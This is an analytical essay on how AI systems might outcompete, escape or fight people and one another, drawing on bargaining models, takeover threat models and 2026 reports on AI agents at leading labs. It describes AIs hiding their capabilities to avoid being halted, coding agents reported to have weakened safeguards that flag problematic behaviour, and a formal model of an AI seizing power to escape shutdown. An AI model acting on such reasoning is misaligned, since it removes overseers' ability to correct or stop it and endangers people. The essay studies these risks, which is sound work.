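Inspection is less reliable if the inspectors are AIs from the same population, since Mohseni assumes that misaligned inspectors report nothing. With the same numbers, suppose a fully aligned group of inspectors would catch 90% of misaligned AIs. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below about 44% of the population and take over if they start above it. If the catch rate is only 60%, this tipping point falls to about 17%, and if it is below 50%, misaligned variants spread from any starting point. Mohseni recommends using inspectors from outside the population they inspect.

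Inspection could also get harder as AIs improve. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI benefits from hiding its ability whenever it expects to gain more by continuing than it loses by hiding. This also applies to aligned AIs that value continuing, so an AI hiding its ability would not prove that it was misaligned.

He also simulates a gradual change from weak AIs that depend on people to powerful ones that do not. If the mix of AI variants stays fixed, people on average become worse off than they were before AI about 75% of the way through the change. This happens at 68% with slow selection among the variants, 49% with medium selection, and 29% with fast selection. The selection speeds are illustrative, but the simulation shows how selection can shorten the time people have to prepare.

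These results assume that AIs that keep more resources spread faster. That would be reasonable if AIs owned property and paid for their own copies. At present, developers decide how many copies to run, and they have no reason to make more of an AI that keeps its earnings from them.

### Developers and customers as breeders

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication rather than natural selection. Customers mostly want systems that follow instructions, and developers can retire the ones that don't. In Mohseni's terms, losing customers or being replaced is a penalty, possibly a large one.

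This reply is strong for traits that people can see, such as whether a dog bites. But Hendrycks points out that *appearing* useful helps a product spread as well as being useful does. Customers may not know how an agent got its results, and some would not ask. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October report by OpenAI that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. OpenAI found out and could act, but agents that weaken such safeguards make it harder for people to detect bad traits and select against them.

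Developers and customers also face competitive pressure. A company may prefer an AI that asks permission but buy one that does not, because its rivals have bought such systems.

### A common floor for human review

Regulation could remove that pressure. If the law required human approval for every task, both companies in the earlier example would finish ten tasks a day, and neither would lose customers to the other. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. Such rules could cover the use of AI as well as its development.

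Requiring approval for everything would make each company leave 40 possible tasks undone every day. A rule limited to decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse would leave far fewer undone and would probably last longer. It would have to guarantee reviewers enough time and the authority to refuse. Otherwise a company could give one person 50 approvals a day, and that person would sign them all without proper review.

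The rule would also protect companies only from competitors that had to obey it. Foreign companies might not have to, and governments face similar pressure to delegate decisions in war. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that came to depend on AI companies might weaken the rule, so the rule would be easier to establish while governments still depend on people.

### Keeping ownership with people

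Bostrom and Hanson suggest that people could live on what they own even if they stopped making most decisions. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, says there is fairly little risk that people would lose too much of their property to theft or clever deals, or have too many children to support. For people who own nothing, *Superintelligence 17* describes a proposal to give every citizen a varied portfolio of shares at 18, perhaps with a temporary ban on selling them.

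But like Hanson's retirees, rich owners might have little influence, and their share of the wealth could also shrink. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, AIs with property rights own the other 10%, and capital earns 20% a year. The AIs reinvest all their earnings, while people spend half of theirs. Human wealth then grows by 10% a year and AI wealth by 20%. After 26 years, people are about twelve times as rich as at the start, but they own less than half of the capital.

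A law barring AIs from owning property would prevent this outcome, as would a tax on their wealth. Neither would solve the problem facing the boards of directors in Critch's scenario, who own or represent the owners of everything in the production web but cannot tell what it is doing. Shareholders can vote out a manager only if they have an alternative and some way to judge whether it would be better.

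### What AI agents do at the leading companies

AI companies are among the first to delegate difficult work to AI on a large scale. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use agents. EconoTimes reports its estimates of how often agents finished a research task without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
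|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase since March may not be due only to better agents.

One researcher may now oversee several agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before. At the busiest point of an average day, more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 people, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical,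 but the answer fits the first step of the argument, which is that a team that refused to use agents would expect to fall behind.

Anthropic estimates that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. If METR is right, delegating work to AI is already giving developers the kind of advantage that would force competitors to do the same.

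People still do much of the thinking and checking. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate some of the key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. In an earlier article on OpenAI's research, The Rundown AI noted that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Review also remains worthwhile. In October, OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated mathematics manuscripts after a sign error was found, and revised fourteen others the same day.

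Competition has not displaced safety work at OpenAI either. EconoTimes reports that the company's contributions to safety and alignment research, measured in weeks of work, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. A visible failure can therefore reverse the trend toward less oversight, at least temporarily.

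These figures show that delegation is growing quickly, but not that people can no longer take the work back. Researchers choose what to delegate. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. AI companies also have unusually good reasons to use agents and unusually skilled staff to check them, so their experience is little evidence of how banks, hospitals or government offices will delegate.

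## Whether a balance of power among AIs would last

People can play AIs off against one another, or switch from one to another, only while more than one exists. If a single system defeats or absorbs the rest, people lose every protection that depends on rivalry.

An AI could end a balance of power if it gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take complete control over all others. Being ahead would not be enough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not conquer the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs and a war would have brought enormous losses. An AI would need a lead that it could turn into victory before its rivals caught up, and it would have to want to use that lead.

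### How large a lead one AI would need

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether a balance of power would last using three lengths of time: how long the leading AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack, how long the second AI needs to prepare a defence, and how far the second AI lags behind. An attack here means an action that permanently disables any rival that has no defence. The leader wins if the attack time is shorter than the lag and the defence time combined.

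Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. A rival that is 15 days behind has its defence ready on day 18, before the attack finishes, so both AIs survive. If the attack takes only 6 days, the leader wins unless the rival is less than 3 days behind. In one of the paper's examples, somebody who expects the rival to be months behind, but expects attacks and defences to take days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more.

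An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. If it failed, other AIs could retaliate or refuse to trade with it, so a chance of success might not be enough reason to try. It would also have to defeat all of its rivals. If it had an independent 80% chance against each one, its chance of defeating four would be only 41%. An AI that did not know whether it was ahead would have more reason to prepare a defence, since a rival might already be planning an attack.

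### How far apart developers might succeed

The first developer to succeed could have a very short lead if many others were close behind. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, imagine 1,000 teams that all succeed within a year. If the teams were evenly spaced, they would succeed about nine hours apart. If the dates were random, the gap between the first two teams would still average about nine hours, but half the time it would be less than about six. Only an extremely fast attack could exploit such a lead.

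Real projects are not spread like this. Turchin and Denkenberger think there are probably 1,000 AI teams, but that most work on narrow systems rather than general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at AGI. Only a few developers can afford the computing power for the most capable models. If five teams finished on random dates within a year, the first two would finish about two months apart on average.

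The dates when different developers reach superintelligence would not be independent. Developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, which keeps them close together, although a secret discovery or a much larger supply of chips could put one far ahead. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a team might also start its own AI's self-improvement early if it learned that another team had begun. That would make several comparable AIs more likely, but at least one of them would have had less testing.

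Even a very short lead can be decisive if whoever succeeds first can shut out everyone else. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed rival patent papers for the telephone within hours of each other in 1876. Bell received the patent and kept it through years of lawsuits.

### Whether self-improvement widens the gap

Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on how fast an AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts, but if it takes years, several projects are likely to be making the transition at the same time. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Bostrom also expects further improvement to become easier as an AI improves, which would increase the leader's advantage. They contrast this with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that intelligence may grow only logarithmically,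 in which case rivals would narrow the gap.

The disagreement is partly about returns to research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses models in which an AI's capability, A, grows at a rate of kA^r. Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1, exponential if r is 1, and faster than exponential if r is above 1. The table applies this equation to two AIs that follow the same path three months apart, and shows how many times as capable the leader is. Both start with a capability of 1, and k is 1 per year.

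| Time since the leader started | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 21 months | 1.15 | 1.28 | 4.00 |

The follower is always three months behind, but this lag matters less over time when r is 0.5 and more over time when r is 1.5.

In one model of AI research that Ord describes, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra research labor speeds up progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The speedup is less than proportional if researchers duplicate one another's work. The leader's advantage grows if λ is larger than β. Small differences in λ and β matter a great deal, and estimates of both are uncertain.

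When r is 1.5, the equation predicts infinite capability after two years, which is impossible. Ord argues that growth this steep is harder to achieve than such models suggest. Each AI has to build and test its successor, and the growth curve can approach vertical only if the time this takes shrinks toward zero. Once developers cannot shorten that time further, the explosive period probably ends. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists other proposed bottlenecks, including computing power and physical limits.

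If the leader reached a firm limit, a rival three months behind would catch up three months later. Catching up would preserve the balance only if the leader had not already used its advantage. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

Copying makes it harder for one AI to stay far ahead of the others. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The figures come from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which cautions that future open models may not match the most recent jumps in ability. Espionage could close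 the gap faster, since a thief who stole a model's weights would not have to repeat the research.

A shorter lag does not always mean a smaller gap in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% to 55% as long as the leader's. If progress sped up, rivals would have to copy faster to keep the gap in ability from growing.

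### How close the leading developers are now

Public measurements suggest that the leading AI companies have similarly capable models. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to an Epoch analysis from September, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point lead equaled about four months of progress. But by November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

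Models that tie on a general index can still differ greatly in a particular skill that matters in a conflict, such as hacking or weapons design. A high score also does not mean that a model can run things by itself. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

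Public scores can also mislead because companies use stronger models internally before releasing them. At 14 points a year, an extra six months of hidden progress would put a company seven points ahead, more than the lead Fable 5.2 briefly held. Even a released model may have abilities that most users never see. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organizations can apply to use Mythos for work in those fields.

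Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model implies that AIs could be discouraged from attacking because none could be sure that it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues worry that two states might instead each overestimate their strength and go to war expecting to win. Uncertainty about relative strength probably restrains an AI or a state that expects disaster if it is wrong, but not one that is overconfident or fears it will soon fall behind.

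### Attack and defence

If attacking were much easier than defending, even a small lead could be decisive. The strongest recent evidence on hacking comes from the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026). The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, put its design through a security review, and did not plant any way to break in.

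In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A network that keeps out one generation of models may therefore fail every time against the next.

The test favored the attacker. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. A real security team could notice an intruder, disconnect machines and restore lost data, and a defending AI might do this as quickly as the attacker worked. The result therefore shows that AI can find ways into a well-designed network, but not which side would win if both had equally good AI. Breaking into a company is also much easier than permanently disabling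 a rival AI that may have copies elsewhere. Still, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the result was serious enough for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organizations to reassess their resilience now.

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it when both invest a lot.

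Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has not fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance if the defender fixes everything it finds | Attacker's chance if the defender fixes 90% of what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
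| 99% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 10% | Almost 100% |

Better AI helps attackers first and eventually helps defenders, but only if repairs keep up with the discovery of flaws. Repairs often fall behind because somebody has to write each fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt hospitals across England that had not installed the fix. AI could speed up writing, testing, and installing fixes. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how the two bodies are exploring the use of leading models to defend government systems.

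The balance may be different for other weapons. Rendall and colleagues note fears that AI could help attackers invent new biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that protect a country's nuclear missiles. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts to neutralize nuclear weapons, even by a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could fall far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to conquer.

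### When one attacker is enough

Aligned AIs could have far more resources than a misaligned one and still fail to protect people, because they might have to stop every attempt to cause a catastrophe. If they faced one attempt a month and had a 99% chance of stopping each, the chance that they had stopped them all would fall below one-half in just under six years.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying. If defenders traced every failed attempt to its source and disabled the attacker for good, a single misaligned AI would have only a 1% chance of success. Catching it would be harder if it had hidden copies of itself. Aligned AIs might also have to wait for human approval before acting, and would avoid methods that harmed bystanders. They could improve their chances by searching for dangerous projects before an attack, but this might require access to every large data center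 in the world, and defenders with that much power would no longer be part of a balance.

A January paper examines when an AI would have a reason to attack. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit of value per period but faces a probability p that people will shut it down in each period. It can instead seize power at a one-time cost of C, after which it is safe from shutdown. If γ is its discount factor, its net gain from seizing power is:

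γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, seizing power is worth 99 to the AI, before subtracting what it loses in the takeover, and not seizing power is worth 50.25. The AI therefore gains by seizing power if it loses less than 48.75 in doing so. Saklakov argues that if the gain is zero or more, a single AI and a human authority cannot have a stable peace, because people would expect a takeover and try to shut the AI down first.

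Saklakov conjectures that one such AI could destabilize a system of many AIs. People and other AIs would have to respond to the danger it posed, which could set off an arms race or a wider conflict. Peace would probably require every advanced AI to expect that seizing power would leave it worse off.

Saklakov does not prove this or model several AIs. The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but rivals could make it fail. Suppose the only penalty for attempting a takeover is that failure leaves the AI with nothing. With the numbers above, the AI then gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is more than about 51%. Strong rivals could therefore keep an AI peaceful without changing its goals, but only while they remained strong and willing to resist, and only if the AI judged its chances correctly.

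### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also try to preserve the balance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on a rival's training runs, then attack power supplies or data centers if those failed. If every state expected its bid for dominance to be sabotaged, none would gain by making one.

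One problem is detecting a rival's progress. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Governments might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until a rival had nearly built it.

The risk of escalation also makes a threat to sabotage a rival's AI less believable. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think a state might take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when there is still time for limited sabotage, and most believable when there is little time left for anything but a major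 attack.

A developer could also spread its computing across many places. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of noticing a secret project, and an attack on a data center has a 50% chance of disabling it. A project in one data center then has a 70% chance of surviving. If the developer has three data centers and can finish with any one of them, the chance rises to about 93%. Threats of sabotage would give developers a reason to disperse and hide their work, which would also make peaceful inspection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, leaving few obvious targets.

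Sabotage could still buy time by delaying a project. It might also persuade states to accept inspections as a less dangerous way of reassuring one another. But the threat is meant to deter governments, which have cities and economies to lose. It would do much less to deter an AI that had already escaped its developer's control.

### Mergers and treaties

A balance could also end peacefully. Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units, and the stronger AI would have a 60% chance of winning the rest. On average, the stronger AI would get 48 units from a war and the weaker one would get 32. Both would be better off with any agreement that gave the stronger AI between 48 and 68 units. They could sign a treaty or merge by building a joint successor.

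If neither AI cared about people, and people could not affect the outcome of a war, neither AI would have to offer them anything. If the weaker AI were aligned, it could get between 32 and 52 units and use them for people's benefit. This might be enough for people to live extremely well, but they would depend on that AI to negotiate for them.

A merger would also end people's ability to turn to a competitor. A treaty might preserve that ability if the AIs stayed separate and could still compete for human customers or report one another's misconduct. But if the treaty created a common authority that no signatory could resist, the AIs would together form a singleton.

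Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, so people could try to include their own rights in a treaty, such as a veto over changes to its terms or the power to shut down an AI that broke them. People would have to secure these rights early, as with any promise from an AI that is growing stronger. Even an aligned AI might trade these rights away to get people more land and energy.

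## War between AIs with humans as collateral damage

If AIs can neither deter one another nor reach an agreement, they might fight. Many people could then die without any system intending to kill them, as civilians do in wars between states.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem described the beginnings of such a conflict in his 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in a passage that Turchin and Denkenberger quote at length. One of Lem's characters supposes that the United States and the Soviet Union have built the best weapons they can. Only the high command is left to improve, and since nobody can improve the human brain, both sides build strategic computers. The character then reasons as follows:

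1. A machine that sees ten moves ahead always beats one that sees eight or nine, so neither side can stop enlarging its machine.
2. A larger machine needs more information about society and more influence over it. It might decide, for example, that the country should produce more of a certain kind of steel, and ask for a loan to pay for it.
3. If parliament debates the loan, the other side may take the lead, so parliament loses its say.
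4. The machine's first demand is always to increase "the brain itself", and everything else follows from that.

The earth becomes a chessboard on which people are the pawns. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Lem's character concludes that this game would be even more destructive than nuclear war, so nuclear war would be better. They note that companies have driven the real AI race more than governments have. But the pressure in Lem's third step also leads companies to stop waiting for human approval once their competitors have.

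### Why friendly AIs might arm

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that rivalry would push AIs to build weapons whatever their goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to protect everyone on Earth has to be able to reach them all and stop any other AI that would harm them, so it needs ways to kill an opponent or force it to change course. A rival that detects these preparations has a reason to arm too.

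Two AIs that want the best for people might still disagree about what that is. If neither can be sure that the code the other shows it is real, both have to prepare for a fight. AIs that never plan to go to war may still build weapons to get better terms in negotiations, as states do.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a superintelligence's foresight and restraint could prevent an arms race only if there were a single AI, because an arms race results from how several parties respond to one another. In the 1940s, some people correctly predicted that a nuclear arms race would produce enough weapons to destroy humanity, and the race happened anyway.

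Their argument is strongest for AIs with unlimited goals, which conflict with almost everyone else's. An AI that only wanted to run one country's hospitals would not need to rule the world, but they think it would still have to adopt military goals until it had won, or else lose to AIs that had already adopted them. This assumes that attackers have the advantage. If defence were easier, an AI with modest goals could protect itself and leave its rivals alone.

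An arms race between AIs could harm people even without a war. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the Soviet Union invested heavily in its military instead of in the welfare it had promised workers. An AI could likewise spend most of its resources preparing for future wars and never return to helping people.

### How people would get hurt

AIs and people would depend on much of the same infrastructure. An AI that cut the power to a rival's data center might also cut it to the surrounding city's hospitals, water pumps and refrigerated food storage. Precise attacks would be difficult because AIs at war would probably hide copies of themselves in many places.

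Cyberweapons can also spread far beyond their targets. In 2017, Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with malicious software called NotPetya. It spread around the world and halted work at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck, among many others. The US government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

Other weapons have global side effects that would harm people more than machines. After a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries that had stayed out of the fighting. An AI with a secure energy supply could survive the resulting famine. An AI might also use an engineered disease, which cannot infect computers, against the people who maintain its rival's machines. Turchin and Denkenberger add that if an AI crashed during a war, the autonomous weapons it controlled might keep fighting.

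An AI might attack people because a rival AI cares about them. Nuclear strategists call an attack on cities rather than military forces a "counter-value" attack. Threatening people gives an AI no leverage over a rival indifferent to them, but it could be very effective against an aligned one. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI threatening to torture people unless its rival switches itself off. The aligned AI could remove the reason for such threats by never giving in to them, but only if its rival believed it would hold out.

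Fighting could also escalate before anyone had time to intervene. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, automated trading programs helped drive US share prices down by nearly a tenth. Much of the fall happened within minutes, and prices soon recovered most of their losses. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that two military AIs could coexist peacefully and then, within minutes or even milliseconds, start attacking each other with increasingly powerful cyberweapons.

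An automatic five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract helped end the flash crash. An exchange can impose such a pause on all its traders at once, but nobody has that authority over the AIs of rival states. A war may also do permanent damage, whereas markets can recover from a mistaken price.

People might barely notice a war between AIs. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody expects an AI to find all of a rival's backups and then destroy it in a single surprise attack, which people would see only as an unexplained system failure. Disabling an AI might require far less physical force than killing billions of people. But an attacker that missed one hidden copy could face a much longer war, and A. Nobody expects the winner to turn on humans next, to prevent them from building another rival. A quick war would therefore be good for people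 only if they could live safely with the winner.

### Why AIs might avoid war

Both sides can gain by avoiding the destruction of a war, as in the earlier example of a treaty between two AIs. In 1995, James Fearon built what is now the standard bargaining model of war on this idea.

Suppose two AIs are competing for resources worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning them all in a war, but would lose 10 by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each side between 40 and 60. The width of this range, 20, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so the more they would lose in a war, the more room they have for a deal.

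The deal can fail if the AIs disagree about their chances. The table shows what happens when both are too optimistic.

| Chance of winning that each AI believes it has | Least that each will accept | Total needed for peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 80 | Many deals are possible |
| 55% | 45 | 90 | Fewer deals are possible |
| 60% | 50 | 100 | Only an equal split is possible |
| 70% | 60 | 120 | No deal is possible |

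The AIs could correct these errors by showing each other their strength, but they may have good reasons not to. If an AI revealed a software flaw it planned to exploit, its rival would fix the flaw. Rendall and colleagues point out that a side might also enter a confrontation unaware that its opponent had already hacked its systems.

War can start even if neither side is overconfident. Suppose AI A is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or ordinary, with a 50% chance, and only A knows which. AI B makes one final offer:

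- If B offers 60, A accepts whether it is strong or ordinary, and B keeps 40.
- If B offers 40, an ordinary A accepts, and B keeps 60. A strong A fights, which leaves B with an average of 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth 48 to B on average, so B does better by making it and accepting a 30% risk of war. B can't rely on A's claim to be strong, because an ordinary A could make the same claim.

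### Shifting power and prizes that cannot be shared

Two AIs that know each other's strength may still go to war if that strength is about to change. Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth 100 a year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps them for the whole period. B has a 50% chance of winning today but will have only a 10% chance from next year onward.

Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 to B. If B waits, A can offer it at most this year's 100 units. By next year, A could expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 from a war, so it would leave B no more than 100 of the remaining 900. Waiting is worth at most 200 to B, so B attacks. Both would be better off if A promised B a larger share of the later years, but A would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. With these numbers, peace is possible only if B's chance of winning falls no lower than about 42%.

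The problem is worse if what the AIs are competing for makes its owner stronger. For example, if they divide a supply of computer chips, the AI that gets more chips will be better able to win the next dispute.

Some prizes, such as sole command of a nuclear arsenal, cannot be shared. If one AI gets the prize, the other gets nothing, which is worse than the 40 it could expect from war. A coin toss would be worth 50 to each on average, but the loser would then have a reason to fight, so the toss works only if the AIs can bind themselves to accept the result. Otherwise, the winner would have to compensate the loser with something else the loser valued.

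### Whether greater intelligence would prevent war

More intelligent AIs might overcome some of these obstacles. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and avoid some of the emotional and cognitive errors that lead people into war. If AIs could also verify each other's code, A could commit to its later payments, and the loser of a coin toss could be unable to back out. Two AIs might even agree to simulate the war and divide the resources according to the result.

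But a more intelligent AI would probably be better at both bluffing and detecting bluffs. It might also refuse an inspection that would reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. Shifting power could be the hardest obstacle to overcome, because AIs that improve quickly could change their relative strength in weeks, while rising states usually take years or decades. Two AIs could limit this problem by sharing discoveries or improving at the same pace, but they would have to verify that neither was improving in secret.

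The ability to make commitments can itself cause wars. Suppose each AI in the first example can either stay flexible or irreversibly commit to demanding 58 of the 100 units. They choose without seeing each other's decision.

| A's choice | B's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | Each gets 50 |
| Committed | Flexible | A gets 58, and B gets 42 |
| Flexible | Committed | A gets 42, and B gets 58 |
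| Committed | Committed | War, worth 40 to each |

Each AI wants to commit only if the other stays flexible. If neither can predict the other, the model has an equilibrium in which each commits 80% of the time, so both commit and go to war 64% of the time. Each AI's expected payoff is 43.6, but each would get 50 if both stayed flexible.

If an AI's commitment becomes visible as soon as it is made, the first to commit gets the better deal. AI safety researchers call the resulting rush a commitment race. An AI in such a race has an incentive to commit before it has had time to think through the consequences or learn what its rival has done. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an extreme case in which several AIs build doomsday weapons and set them to go off under conditions that cannot all be avoided. They compare this to a game of chicken in which both drivers throw away their steering wheels.

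An AI could avoid the race by making a conditional commitment, for example to stay flexible as long as its rival does. To do this, it must see what the rival has committed to before it acts. Intelligence therefore makes peace more likely if AIs can inspect each other before they commit, but may make it less likely if they can commit before inspecting each other.

### Why a bargain can ignore people

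The only losses from war in Fearon's model are those of the two sides. If B were an AI that did not care about humans, it would still make the low offer and accept the 30% risk of war, even if a war between AIs would also kill a billion people.

Suppose instead that B cares about people and counts their deaths in a war as a loss of 30 to itself. If its low offer led to war, B would now get −10 instead of 20. The low offer would be worth 39 on average, less than the 40 that B is sure to keep by offering 60. B would therefore make the generous offer, which would prevent war but give an ordinary A 20 units more than necessary. One caring AI can thus be enough to prevent a war, but its concern for people weakens its bargaining position, which a selfish rival can exploit.

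Peace between the AIs may not protect people either, because the AIs could agree to divide resources that people need. They could also fight indirectly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in regional wars that killed many people in other countries.

### War between AIs and humans

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AIs with roughly equal collective power. He does not apply it to much stronger AIs, because people could not harm them enough in a war. When the sides are more equal, he sees a significant risk of war even if both act rationally.

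Humans and AIs would find it unusually difficult to agree on each side's odds of winning a war between them. There has never been such a war, and nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning one. Humans might also assume that AIs will always obey, and so put the human chance of victory at 100%.

Goldstein also expects power to shift quickly as AIs improve, perhaps in sudden jumps. He cites work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts continuously, so sudden jumps may be the most dangerous. Disputes over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off switch would be especially hard to settle, because any compromise would change the balance of power for the next negotiation.

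If a war did begin, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Goldstein uses this example, in which the first number is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AIs:

| | AIs fight a limited war | AIs fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| People fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| People fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides prefer a limited war, but each should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often relied on obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. They also spare each other's cities partly because both have cities to lose. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so it would be harder to find limits that worked for both sides.

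Two AIs at war would be more alike than an AI and humans would be, so they might find it easier to agree on limits. But their most natural agreement would be to spare each other's data centers, which would protect cities only if the data centers were inside them.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth and increasing trade between people and AIs. He also considers publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a computing cluster that people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. He considers giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, as well. Moving AI hardware away from people would also reduce the collateral damage from a war between AIs.

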